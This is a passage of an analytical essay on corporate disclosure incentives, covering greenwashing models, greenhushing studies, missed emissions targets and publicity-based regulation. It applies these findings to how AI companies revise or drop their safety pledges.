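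Goetz and Scott proposed a formula for the right penalty for breaking a promise when the other side gave nothing in return. The penalty equals the harm to those who relied on the promise, minus the benefit they would have gained from relying on a kept promise multiplied by the odds, when the promise was made, that it would be kept. If those odds were four to one, the harm 100 and the benefit 20, the penalty would be 100 − (4 × 20) = 20. Goetz and Scott accept that this rule would leave many people uncompensated, but argue that a stricter one would deter more good promises than bad ones. They would be much tougher on anyone who never meant to keep the promise.

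No reporter could calculate this for a safety framework, and a company's critics would dispute the odds. The formula still shows how a penalty that looks fair after a broken promise can be too high for promises not yet made.

### Why the cleaner firm may fall silent

A company also chooses how much to reveal about what it has done. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models this choice. Greenwashing usually means making environmental claims that a company's conduct does not support, but the paper defines it more narrowly as truthfully reporting good results while hiding bad ones. Lyon and Maxwell had noticed that activists often attack firms that claim to be virtuous and leave alone firms that make no such claims. BP, which advertised its efforts on global warming, won a mock award for greenwashing at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg. Exxon, one of the loudest sceptics of climate change,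 attracted less attention from activists.

In their model, a firm has two activities, and each turns out well for the environment with probability r. Investors know r but not the results. The manager learns each result early with probability θ, and investors can't tell whether he has. He wants them to value the firm as highly as possible. He can withhold results but cannot lie, and he can prove anything he reveals.

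An activist watches for firms that announce one success and say nothing about their other activity. If such a firm is hiding a failure, the activist has probability α of catching it and imposing a penalty P. The expected penalty is therefore α × P, much like p × D for a quiet drop. The activist doesn't punish a firm for poor results or for saying nothing at all.

Most of the manager's decisions are easy. He announces successes and keeps quiet about failures. The difficult case is a mixed record, in which he knows of one success and one failure and can reveal both, only the success, or neither.

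In an invented example, a success is worth 10 to investors and a failure is worth nothing. The manager has an even chance of learning each result, and the expected penalty is 10. If he reveals both results, investors value the firm at 10.

Suppose a firm has an 80 percent chance of success on each activity. If its manager says nothing, investors mostly assume that he has no news yet and that the results will be good, so they value the firm at about 12.7. If he reveals only the success, they value it at 18, but the expected penalty reduces that to 8, so he stays silent.

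The manager of a firm with a 40 percent chance of success does best by revealing both results instead. Investors expect little of this firm, so its silence is worth only 5, and revealing just the success is worth 14 minus 10, or 4. Without the activist, both firms would announce the success and hide the failure. The threat of punishment ends greenwashing at both, but the public learns more about the dirtier firm and less about the cleaner one.

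Lyon and Maxwell prove this in general. When the expected penalty is at least as large as the gap in value between a success and a failure, a firm with a mixed record reveals everything if r is below 1/(2 − θ) and says nothing if r is above it. With θ at 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. When the penalty is smaller, some firms in the middle still greenwash, because a success improves their image a lot and an admitted failure would hurt it. The firms that "clam up" under pressure are what Lyon and Maxwell call "uninformed greens", which have good prospects but patchy knowledge of their own effects, while "informed browns" open up.

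The dividing line rises as managers become better informed. With θ at 0.9 it is about 0.91, so only firms with excellent prospects stay quiet. Investors who are confident that a manager knows his results take his silence to mean bad news. Lyon and Maxwell therefore see a case for policies that encourage firms to adopt environmental management systems, which track a firm's environmental effects, even if the systems don't directly help the environment. Managers in the model have no reason to adopt one voluntarily, because it takes away their excuse for saying nothing.

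Required safety testing could have the same effect on AI companies. If everyone knows that a company tests its models, it can't credibly claim to have nothing to report. This might also help explain why Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, committed to regular Risk Reports in 2026 instead of falling silent. But Lyon and Maxwell modelled how firms report results, not how they make promises, so their model can't explain why Anthropic gave up the pledge to pause.

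The evidence Lyon and Maxwell cite mostly supports one half of their result. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, major oil companies on average doubled the space they gave to environmental issues in their annual reports. Firms in sensitive industries such as oil and utilities were also more likely than others to disclose their carbon emissions after shareholders filed resolutions against them. The public expected bad news from these firms. The only evidence they cite that cleaner firms go quiet comes from interviews in which many managers said they did little or nothing to promote their good deeds, partly because they feared seeming self-serving.

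The activist in their model also follows a fixed rule. Real campaign groups and newspapers choose their targets, and they could investigate silent firms as well. If enough of them did, firms would no longer be safe saying nothing.

### When silence counts as bad news

The unraveling argument holds that companies gain nothing by staying silent, because audiences assume the worst. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a monopolist selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about the number, because buyers can count them later. A seller with 100 apples will put that on the label. Buyers then know that an unlabelled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 does better by labelling his too. The same reasoning applies to each lower number, until only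 a seller with an empty box has no reason to label it.

Vague labels don't help the seller either. If a seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If people read safety frameworks this way, they would treat a vague pledge as the weakest promise its wording allows, and a company would gain little by replacing a number with an aspiration.

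The argument holds only if buyers know that the seller has the information and the seller can reveal it in a form that anyone can check at negligible cost. Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to find out whether it has received information. Similarly, in Lyon and Maxwell's model, firms with mixed records approach full disclosure as θ approaches 1.

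A quiet drop breaks the first of these conditions. A buyer can see that a box has no label, but when a company deletes a sentence from its safety framework, readers of the new version see no gap. The same is true of test results that a company never mentioned having. Readers can't assume the worst about an omission they don't notice, so unraveling can't force the company to explain it.

People are too trusting even when they can see that someone is withholding information. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested the argument on 324 people over 45 rounds. In each round, a "sender" saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it truthfully or stay silent. A "receiver" then guessed it. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

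If unraveling had worked, every sender with a 2 or higher would have revealed the number. About 95 percent of those with a 4 or 5 did, but only 44.5 percent of those with a 2. Hiding a 2 was more profitable than revealing it, because receivers tended to guess too high when a sender stayed silent. Many people who used silence shrewdly as senders still made this mistake as receivers.

Experience could correct this. Players eventually behaved as the theory predicts when they saw the true number after every round, but not fully when they saw only summary figures near the end. Jin and colleagues concluded that feedback may need to be immediate, direct or repeated to produce full disclosure. Readers of AI news get very little such feedback, because they seldom learn what a silent company was withholding, and an omission may be months old by the time a watchdog exposes it. A laboratory game can't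 show how large the effect would be in a real market.

Companies with good records sometimes stay silent too. Bond and Zeng (2018) cite research showing that restaurants with the highest hygiene ratings do not display them, while those with somewhat lower ratings do, to distinguish themselves from restaurants rated lower still. That fits the cleaner firm in Lyon and Maxwell's model. A newspaper that treated every silent AI company as guilty would therefore sometimes be wrong.

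### Repeated dealings, rivals and staff

The four-option model covers a single decision about a single pledge, but real companies publish successive versions of a framework, often for the same specialist readers. Rasmusen (1989), in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*, summarises an earlier theory in which sellers maintain quality to protect their future profits. Applied to pledges, the theory implies that a company caught quietly dropping one also loses some of the benefit of every promise it makes afterwards, which makes a quiet drop riskier than it is in the model. This matters less to managers who believe that the next year or two will decide the race, because they have less reason to protect their long-term reputation.

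Longer relationships don't necessarily make firms honest. *Can Investors Curb Greenwashing?* (Cartellier, Tankov and Zerbib, 2024) models firms over time, with investors who prefer green companies and penalise past environmental controversies once revealed. Under certain conditions the firms still greenwash, and they put more effort into it the more their investors care about the environment. Investors who care more also pay more for a green image. Similarly, if the public worried more about AI, both B, the reward for a safety pledge, and the penalties for breaking one might rise.

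The model also leaves out rivals, whose choices affect how hard a promise is to keep. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that when one AI company weakens its standards, the others face market incentives to follow. Their own pledges become harder to keep, and revising them may draw less criticism, since reporters have less of a story when everyone has done the same. Harsh coverage of the first company to move could therefore protect promises at other companies, a benefit that no single company's calculation includes. But if the first company explained itself fully and still got harsh coverage, its rivals may decide to promise less or to make their own changes quietly.

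Finally, a company's staff may care whether it keeps a promise. Goetz and Scott call the guilt that people feel about breaking their word a "self-sanction", and it applies even if nobody else finds out. Employees who feel it can argue against a change, resign or talk to a reporter, which makes a promise harder to drop and makes outsiders more likely to hear about it. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation he had with Anthropic employees about the policy, they had called it an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it. This is one person's memory of private conversations, but if many of the staff did see the policy that way, weakening it would have caused Anthropic trouble with them even without any press coverage.

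## What happens when companies miss or abandon environmental targets

Bad press can make companies keep their promises only if reporters find out about the broken ones. Climate targets provide a large test of how often reporters find out, because more than a thousand companies had set targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examines what happened to those targets.

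### A thousand targets with one deadline

Jiang and colleagues took the targets from questionnaires that companies fill in each year for CDP, an organisation that collects climate disclosures. They included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

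| What happened to the 2020 target | Companies | Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | Companies whose outcome made the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 | 0 |

The press also ignored more than nine in ten of the successes, so it wasn't especially lenient towards failure. But the three companies whose failures did make the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all already admitted them in their own sustainability reports. Jiang and colleagues found reports for 78 of the companies that failed. Only 26 of these acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". The researchers found no case in which a reporter had uncovered a missed target that the company had kept quiet about.

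The search may have missed some stories because it relied on words in headlines. Its terms for failure were "fail", "miss", "short of", "shy of" and "behind", so it could have missed a headline saying that a company had "dropped" or "ditched" its target, as headlines said of Anthropic's pledge. The zero for disappeared targets is therefore less certain than it looks, though a broader search would probably still find very few.

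### What counts as a disappeared target

A target counted as "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it to CDP before 2021 without having achieved it. For example, a company might announce a 2020 target in 2016, report its progress for two years and then never mention it again. The researchers excluded companies that had stopped answering CDP altogether, and they counted a company as "disappeared" only if it had not achieved or failed any other 2020 target.

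This is close to a quiet drop, but some of the companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports, for example, that Finnair's financial statements for 2020 did not mention its target for that year. By then the airline had set two new targets, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. A reader of the statements couldn't tell whether this was greater ambition or a postponement without knowing whether Finnair had met the first target.

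Where a target that disappeared was a cut in total emissions, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the emissions the company reported for 2020. They found that 63 percent of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same share held for all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 200 avoided reporting a failure, more than twice as many as reported one. The pandemic doesn't explain much of this, because only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020. In the energy sector, only two companies failed, while 39 percent of targets disappeared.

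Targets disappeared more often in countries that require environmental disclosure or put a price on carbon. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less harmful to let a target disappear than to miss it, which fits the pessimistic prediction about harsh coverage. However, targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and at companies whose emissions got more news coverage. Both patterns are correlations and may have other explanations. For instance, companies that are often in the news may also have more money to spend on meeting their targets.

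### Credit for announcing, no penalty for missing

Companies that missed their environmental targets did not fare noticeably worse afterwards than companies that met them. Their share prices, the tone of their press coverage, their environmental ratings and the number of environmental shareholder proposals did not change significantly, except that the rating agency MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets.

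When companies had first announced these targets, by contrast, the tone of their coverage had improved over the long term, and so had their ratings from two agencies. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target without being penalised for missing it, which Jiang and colleagues call a "free lunch". This rewards managers for announcing targets whether or not they expect to meet them, and for saying little when the targets expire. The companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if they had noticed that others missed targets without being penalised. But the keenest companies tend to join voluntary schemes first, so the later ones might have had worse records anyway.

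Investors don't seem to have rewarded companies much for announcing targets. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a larger follow-up, identified 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall when companies made them. The falls were larger for companies whose disclosures were more credible, and companies with larger falls later cut their emissions more. Investors apparently believed those companies and expected the cuts to be expensive. The researchers think some managers announced targets anyway because their pay depended partly on environmental goals.

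Hardly anyone knew about the missed targets, because only three failures were in the news, so the lack of penalties does not show that the public forgives them. Trellis reported that shares in two companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, fell after such news, by 4.2 and 5.8 percent relative to the market. Both had admitted missing their targets, and Jiang and colleagues worry that such companies will be punished more than "those sweeping their failure under the rug".

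Apart from any punishment, the coverage of FedEx was useful because it drew attention to a problem other companies face. FedEx had explained that it was struggling partly because sustainable aviation fuel was scarce, and the trade press then wrote about the shortage.

### When a campaign group makes the accusation

Publicity looks more effective when outsiders check whether a company does what it says. In *The Value of NGO Activism*, Brendel, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied 1,211 public accusations that companies had made false or misleading claims about their environmental or social record. Between 2011 and 2022, 329 campaign groups, including Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth, made these accusations against 286 listed companies in 24 countries. Nestlé faced the most, with 77, followed by Coca-Cola with 70. Only about 14 percent were about companies acting against their own public promises.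 Many of the rest concerned advertisements and product labels.

The researchers did not check whether the accusations were true. They argue that most were probably well founded, because they found only one company that had sued over an accusation in the sample, and a court dismissed most of its claims.

In the 2026 version of the paper, the average company's shares fell 0.34 percent relative to the market over the three days around an accusation. The fall was about 0.6 percentage points larger if the accusation concerned an environmental issue that matters financially in the company's industry. Negative news coverage rose by 14.6 percent, but this was only 0.053 articles per accusation, or roughly one extra critical article for every 19 accusations. The researchers also couldn't separate independent reporting from articles that repeated a campaign group's press release.

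Brendel and colleagues matched each company accused over its climate claims with up to three companies in the same industry that had similar size and emissions but had not been accused, then compared the groups from two years before the accusation to two years after. Direct emissions per dollar of revenue fell by 8 to 9 percent at the accused companies relative to the others. Emissions from bought energy fell by 10 to 11 percent on the same measure, though some of that fall may be due to programmes the companies launched in the same year for other reasons.

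The fall in direct emissions had partly reversed by the second year. Brendel and colleagues suggest that companies made quick operational changes while under scrutiny, and that lasting cuts would have required new equipment. Both falls were concentrated in companies with many institutional investors from countries with stewardship codes, which encourage investors to press companies on such matters. The other companies showed no significant change. This suggests that an accusation worked largely by giving investors something to raise with management.

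In the August 2025 version of the paper, Brendel and colleagues reported that a rise in supply-chain emissions had entirely offset the accused companies' cuts, which would mean the companies had moved pollution elsewhere. In the 2026 version, they matched companies more closely and looked only at suppliers' emissions, because data on emissions from customers' use of the products was often missing. They still estimated a rise, but it was no longer statistically significant, which makes displacement less likely without ruling it out.

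Accusations about waste had a weaker effect. The accused companies became slightly more likely to report a waste-reduction initiative, but their hazardous waste did not fall significantly. In the 2025 version, the researchers also found that companies responded in the press to only 10 percent of all accusations and conceded something in 4 percent. They interpreted this silence as a strategy to avoid drawing more attention.

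The study provides little evidence on whether companies promised less after an accusation, because the researchers tracked emissions and policies rather than the number or precision of later claims. In one of their examples, though, a company did change what it said. TotalEnergies revised its advertising after the group Climate Action challenged it in 2023 over its "climate-neutral" heating oil. If the claim was misleading, revising it was a good result, but not the same as cutting emissions.

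### Pollution figures for every plant

Since 1987 the American government has required industrial plants to report how much of certain toxic substances they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Because reporting is mandatory, the inventory is quite different from a voluntary target.

Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that when the EPA published its inventory of companies' toxic releases in June 1989, reporters were more likely to write about companies with higher releases. The companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value that day. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information as Regulation*, found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

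Later work complicates these two results, which have often been cited as evidence that publicity disciplines companies. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a working paper on petroleum refineries, concluded that the fall in their toxic releases was largely a by-product of ordinary regulation of other air pollutants. Earlier studies had treated companies as separate cases even though they had all reported on the same day. Once the paper corrected for this, the share price falls for petroleum companies were no longer statistically significant. The paper tentatively attributed any effect of disclosure to state and local governments' use of the figures.

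Cohen himself became more cautious in *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (2001). He still thought that the inventory had clearly led companies to improve, but said that nobody fully understood how. Several studies of other environmental bad news had suggested that share prices fell only by about as much as investors expected a company to pay in fines and clean-up costs, with no further fall for damage to its reputation. Many environmental managers had also told him that they watched their competitors' figures closely to see how they ranked, which managers can do without any press coverage.

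Local newspapers gave little coverage to the inventory's annual release. Pacific Standard's *Why the Decline of Newspapers Is Bad for the Environment* describes a search for such stories, which found coverage of only 4 percent of the 20 largest polluters in each state. Local papers still seem to deter misconduct more broadly. After a local newspaper closed, according to Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, violations at nearby facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1 percent and the penalties for them by 15.2 percent.

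### The chemical industry's vague pledge

Researchers used the same inventory to test a voluntary pledge that an industry made in response to bad publicity. Accidents in the 1980s damaged the reputation of American chemical companies. The worst, at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989 the industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

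According to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the programme had ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but it set no levels of performance. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and they point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

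Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, doesn't seem to have reduced pollution. In one of King and Lenox's analyses, members improved more slowly than non-members, and in another the difference was not significant. But companies with harder problems may have been more likely to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* For companies with several plants, they predicted membership partly from conditions at the company's other plants, which should affect whether the company joins but not how much the plant being studied pollutes. Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, members did not reduce pollution relative to output any more than comparable non-members did. The researchers used the number of employees as a rough measure of output. In some versions of the analysis, joining raised members' air pollution,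 weighted by toxicity, by 7 to 9 percent, about as much as the industry normally cuts in a year.

King and Lenox argue that such a programme can make things worse by acting as a "smoke screen". Without a shared code, companies respond to criticism in different ways, and outsiders can learn from the differences. Once every company has signed the same code, the careless ones look much like the careful ones. The vaguely worded White House commitments on AI carried a similar risk. Responsible Care shows that an industry under heavy criticism can respond with a promise too vague to break, though it is a single programme and the industry might have produced something equally vague without Bhopal.

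### One press release and 210 inspections

The best evidence that publicity can change conduct comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American agency that inspects workplaces, told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Just before the change, in a region that already used a cutoff, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275 and issued a press release describing its missing guardrails and unsafe wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day (Johnson 2017).

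In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) isolated the effect of publicity on other workplaces much better than the studies of pollution and climate claims could. OSHA issued press releases only for fines above a cutoff, and workplaces fined slightly less than that were probably much like those fined slightly more. OSHA also hadn't told the public about the cutoff, so employers had little chance to keep their fines below it.

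Johnson (2022) found that after an OSHA press release, other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres had 73 percent fewer violations and also fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The effect was larger in places with strong local newspapers.

The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) found that employers responded a great deal in areas where unions were strong, but did not improve at all where unions were weak. The most likely explanation is that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions. If employers had instead responded because they feared that OSHA would inspect them next, those in weakly unionised areas should have improved too. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, though, because an employee's complaint can trigger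 an inspection.

These results give reason to hope that a harsh story about one AI company will make others more careful, because the workplaces that improved had not been in the news themselves. But the effect may not carry over, since those workplaces improved their compliance with safety law, and AI companies have written most of their own rules.

### When publicity changed conduct

In the workplace case, an inspector had established the breach and fined the employer before any reporter heard of it. Nobody did this for the 2020 climate targets, so reporters learned of a failure only if the company disclosed it. Outsiders have mostly had the same difficulty telling whether AI companies are following their safety frameworks, as Ryan Greenblatt did with Anthropic's security rules. An auditor's finding would give reporters firmer evidence.

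Naming one company or plant also helped. Before Responsible Care, polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a company that cleaned up its plants could expect little credit. Stories saying that "AI companies" have retreated from their safety pledges may have the same drawback, because a company that kept a pledge gets the same blame as one that dropped it.

The Toxics Release Inventory provided comparable figures, which made it fairer to name companies and let managers see where they stood. Climate targets are harder to compare because they differ in their starting years, in what they cover and in whether they limit total emissions. Among AI companies, xAI came closest to providing a comparable figure, with its numerical limit on the MASK test. But figures can mislead. Cohen warned that a company might cut a trace of a notorious carcinogen because the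 public could see it, and put off dealing with a much larger release of something else. He also noted that researchers had often found it nearly impossible to build broad measures of environmental performance across industries. Measuring the safety of AI models is unlikely to be easier.

Even a verified, well-publicised breach had little effect unless someone, such as a union or a determined investor, could act on it. At an AI company, technical staff might be able to do so, as they are hard to replace.

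The largest difference is that a company with a voluntary target can try to avoid more bad press by dropping the target, or by talking less about its environmental goals in general, a practice called greenhushing. An employer can't repeal the safety laws, and a chemical plant can't legally stop reporting its emissions, so the surest way for either to avoid criticism is to improve.

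## Companies that went quiet about environmental goals

Jason Jay, who studies corporate sustainability at MIT, told the World Economic Forum (2022) that public claims raise expectations and draw scrutiny, which tempts companies to go quiet about their environmental goals, a practice called greenhushing. If people yell at a company for moving too slowly, he said, "that creates an incentive to be a little quieter". If scrutiny causes much greenhushing, harsh coverage could plausibly lead AI companies to promise less too. Jay doubted that greenhushing would spread worldwide, because about 160 large companies are thought to produce 80 percent of global emissions, and all of them are already under too much scrutiny to go quiet.

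### Telling silence from inaction

A company that says nothing about the climate may be keeping quiet about good work, or it may not have done any. To tell which, researchers need to measure what a company does separately from what it says. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of how to measure greenwashing, calls companies that say little "silent green" if they do a lot and "silent brown" if they do little. Only the silent green companies are greenhushing, because the silent brown ones have little good work to keep quiet about.

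Measures of what a company says about the climate and what it does can both mislead. A company might cut its climate advertising while its annual report stays the same length, so the result depends on which of these researchers examine. Conduct is harder to measure, because outsiders learn much of what they know about a company's environmental record from the company itself. If it stops publishing details of its work, it can appear to have stopped the work.

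Independent certificates partly solve this problem. Monash Lens' *Greenhushing* reports that many Australian companies with carbon-neutral certification don't advertise it, even though they measure, reduce and offset their emissions.

In *An investigation of how and why organizations enact greenhushing*, Khan, Acuti and colleagues compared the online content of 300 hotels with the hotels' sustainability ratings. They found widespread greenhushing, especially among the less sustainable hotels. Some of this silence may be hard to distinguish from inaction, because hotels that have done little have little to report. Their interviews with 16 people who market services give better evidence of motives. The marketers feared accusations of greenwashing and lacked confidence in their own practices. Nieto-Garcia, one of the researchers, adds in a summary, *‘Greenhushing’ is a trend that leaves businesses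 downplaying their environmental wins* (2025), that businesses rely too heavily on certifications.

"Value of Silence", a study by Sonam Singh and four co-authors, found that up to one-quarter of firms make substantive environmental improvements but choose not to communicate them, according to Hulbert (2026) in *Sounds of silence*. This is the highest academic estimate here, and any such share depends on where researchers draw the line between a real improvement and a trivial one. It also doesn't show how many of these firms would speak up if they faced less criticism.

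### A good rating that companies kept to themselves

Carlos and Lewis (2017), in *Strategic Silence*, studied whether members of the Dow Jones Sustainability Index publicised their membership. The index admits companies that do well in a sustainability assessment, so Carlos and Lewis did not have to measure conduct themselves. Since they knew which companies belonged, they could not mistake a company that had failed to qualify for one that had qualified but kept quiet about it.

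Members were more likely to withhold the news when a threat to their reputation left them open to charges of hypocrisy. A company criticized for pollution, for instance, might expect ridicule if it advertised a sustainability award. This fits the experiments in which people resented hypocrites for claiming credit they hadn't earned. It is also some of the best evidence that companies stay quiet because they fear criticism rather than because they have nothing to report.

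But these companies were silent about the honour of being included in the index. They had not withdrawn a promise or stopped the work that earned them a place, and anyone could still look up which companies were included. When an AI company keeps quiet about a safety test, outsiders usually have no such list to check.

### Whether the most active companies say less

*Greenhushing and Reputational Threat*, a 2026 study hosted by a research alliance on sustainable finance, tested the broader prediction that companies would disclose more as they did more for sustainability, but only up to a point, after which the most active would disclose less. The researchers also predicted that companies with better reputations would disclose less overall and go quiet sooner.

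In their model, investors can't see how well a company manages its environmental and social effects, so they guess from the number of initiatives it runs. The more a company publicises its work, the more likely outsiders are to examine it. Well-run companies usually pass the examination. Badly run companies publicise themselves just as much, because saying less would reveal that they are badly run. Publicity is measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and costs half the square of its amount, so the best amount for a well-run company equals the improvement in standing it can expect from an examination.

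Suppose, using invented numbers, that a well-run company passes an examination 80 percent of the time and a badly run one 40 percent. If investors initially think a well-run company has a 30 percent chance of being well run, an examination will raise that to about 39 percent on average. A well-run company that starts at 90 percent will rise to about 91 on average, and one that starts at 5 will rise to about 8. Publicity therefore helps well-run companies most when investors are unsure about them.

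The researchers attribute the silence of the most active companies to the threat to their reputation. In their equation, however, an examination never lowers a well-run company's expected standing, which suggests a milder explanation, that these companies say less because they have little left to prove.

If examiners in the model become harder on everyone, so that well-run companies pass half the time and badly run ones a quarter of the time, the company that started at 30 percent can expect to reach only 34 percent, and it will publicise less. If examiners instead get better at telling companies apart, passing 80 percent of the well-run ones and only 20 percent of the badly run ones, it can expect to reach 52 percent, and it will publicise more. A press that criticises every AI company alike would resemble the first case.

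The researchers tested their predictions on data from 1,512 large listed companies from 2003 to 2022. They matched each company's disclosure with its actions the year before, which left 17,012 yearly observations. They scored internal action from 21 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had committed to reducing pollution, and external action from 24, such as whether it had reported on its efforts to cut greenhouse gases. The average company scored 0.41 out of 1 for internal action and 0.64 for external action.

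The evidence that the most active companies disclose less is weak. When the researchers sorted companies into ten bands by internal action, disclosure still rose slowly in the top band. It fell at the top only after they adjusted for how much each company had disclosed the year before. In the strictest version, companies in the fifth band scored 0.051 higher than those in the bottom band, and companies in the top band scored 0.023 higher. The difference is less than one of the 24 questions, although it could build up over several years. Some of it may arise because a company that already answers yes to nearly every question can't disclose much more on this measure.

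The effect of reputation was about as small. Companies with no public controversies, which the researchers treated as having the best reputation, disclosed about 2.6 points less on a 100-point scale than companies with the worst possible controversy score. But this effect disappeared when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. They think this may be because most companies' controversy scores barely changed. It is also possible that scandal-prone companies differ from others in some other way that makes them disclose more.

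Companies with controversies disclosed slightly more than companies without them, which fits poorly with the view that criticism silences companies. The researchers argue that a company with a clean record has more to lose and so keeps quiet before anyone criticises it. This is possible, but they did not directly measure what managers feared.

### What South Pole's surveys can show

South Pole, a Swiss consultancy that advises companies on climate action, produced the most widely quoted figures on greenhushing. Almost a quarter of the roughly 1,200 companies in its 2022 survey said they would keep something quiet, but later accounts differ on what. *Greenhushing and Reputational Threat* says that these companies did not disclose their science-based emissions targets, which are set in line with what climate science requires. Kondratjeva and Vītiņš (2024), in *Unveiling Greenhushing Practices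 under the European Green Claims Directive*, say that the companies chose not to disclose their progress towards net zero, which a company can do even after announcing a target.

A later South Pole survey covered more than 1,400 companies in 12 countries, all with staff dedicated to sustainability. In nine of 14 industries, most companies said they were telling outsiders less about their net-zero plans. Yet 81 percent of companies thought communicating their net-zero goals was beneficial.

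The companies described their own behaviour to South Pole, which sells services to companies like them. South Pole could not easily check whether a silent company was keeping up its climate work, and a manager whose company has lost interest in the climate may prefer to say it is being discreet. The similarity between South Pole's quarter and the quarter in "Value of Silence" doesn't mean much, because South Pole's figure comes from managers' answers about their targets, while the other is an estimate of firms that hid real improvements.

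One advantage of surveys over the larger datasets is that managers can say they are keeping quiet on purpose. If they also believe that speaking would help them, they presumably expect it to do them more harm than good. The harm could come from bad press, but it could also come from a lawsuit or an angry politician.

### Canada's greenwashing law

Canada is close to a natural experiment on the legal risk because its law changed on a known date. Bill C-59 passed on 19 June 2024 and received royal assent the next day, according to the Canada Climate Law Initiative (2024). It required companies to substantiate their environmental claims, in some cases using an "internationally recognised methodology", and gave third parties a right to bring cases to the Competition Tribunal (Mondaq).

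The Pathways Alliance, a consortium of Canada's six largest oil sands companies, had argued that the bill would stop companies from talking about their environmental performance or plans. Its members had publicly committed to net-zero emissions from oil sands production by 2050, and the alliance had spent millions of dollars on a national campaign about their efforts. As the bill became law, the alliance removed everything from its website and social media except a notice, according to CTV News' *Pathways oilsands group removes website content over anti-greenwashing rules*. A major oil and gas industry group also changed its website.

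In the notice, Pathways Alliance (2024) blamed uncertainty about how the law would work and called the removal "a direct consequence of the new legislation". It said it still believed its claims were true and that it was still committed to its environmental work.

The timing leaves little doubt that the law prompted the removal. Fear of bad press is a poor explanation, because an oil consortium that wipes its website on the day a greenwashing law arrives is likely to attract it. It is harder to say whether the public lost anything of value. If nobody knew which methodologies would satisfy the tribunal, a cautious lawyer might have advised the consortium to take down even accurate claims. But the law was also meant to get rid of claims that companies couldn't support, and some of the deleted material may have fit that description. Removing everything also gave the consortium, which had opposed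 the bill, a conspicuous way to protest.

The government later accepted part of the industry's argument. Its November 2025 budget said that the provisions had "created investment uncertainty" and in some cases had "slowed or reversed efforts to protect the environment". It announced that it would drop the methodology requirement and end third parties' right to bring greenwashing cases directly. The bill introduced that day was much narrower than the announcement, according to *Budget 2025* by the law firm BD&P. According to another law firm, Osler, the changes that took effect on 26 March 2026 removed the methodology requirement for claims about a business or its activities and stopped private parties from challenging such claims before the tribunal. Companies must still have adequate and proper support for their claims.

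If these companies went quiet because of liability, many should start making environmental claims again now that the government has relaxed the law. If they stay quiet, either the remaining rules still worry them or the law was never the main reason. One consortium's reaction is a narrow basis for judging a whole law, but it shows how quickly a company can withdraw voluntary statements when someone can sue over them. Anthropic responded less drastically to California's law, by writing a thinner document for compliance and leaving its detailed policy online.

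### A proposed European law

In March 2023 the European Commission proposed a Green Claims Directive, which would set minimum standards for companies' voluntary environmental claims. Kondratjeva and Vītiņš, two students at the Stockholm School of Economics in Riga, wrote their thesis on whether companies went quiet in anticipation. They started with 1,102 large American and European companies and excluded financial firms.

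To measure what companies told consumers, they counted environmental words on archived copies of company websites from before and after the announcement. For what companies told investors, they used Bloomberg's environmental disclosure scores. They also gave each company a greenwashing score, based on the gap between how much it disclosed and how well it performed, compared with its industry.

Companies with higher greenwashing scores tended to reduce their disclosure to investors after the proposal. If that result is right, the threat of regulation mainly led companies that had been exaggerating to say less, as its designers would want. The students found no such link on the websites consumers see, where the more profitable companies cut back whatever their greenwashing score.

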